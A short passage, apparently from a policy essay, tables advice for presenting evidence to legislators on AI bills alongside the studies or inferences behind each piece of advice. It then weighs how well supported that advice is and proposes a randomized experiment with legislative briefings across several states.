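| Advice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Have legislative staff present the evidence | Experiments in one state legislature |
| Recruit a sponsor from the sceptics' party | A survey experiment with American local officials |
| Prefer large studies to small ones | An experiment with Brazilian municipal officials |
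| Count victims in the legislature's own territory | Historical cases, mainly ChoicePoint |
| Use independent evaluators | Inference from senators' trust in Facebook's internal research |
| Add comparison trials and a remedy that fits | Inference from objections that opponents raised |
| Score forecasts | Inference, since no study here tested whether legislators care about a forecaster's record |

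Even the best-supported advice comes from easier subjects, such as help for veterans. The inferences also assume that opponents state their real objections. A legislator who calls a test artificial but is really worried about a local employer will find another objection once the first is answered.

A legislature could test some of this advice cheaply. Its research office could send every member a briefing on an AI bill and include the estimate of local exposure in only half of the copies, chosen at random. A single chamber has too few members to detect a modest effect, so several states would have to run the same experiment and combine their results.
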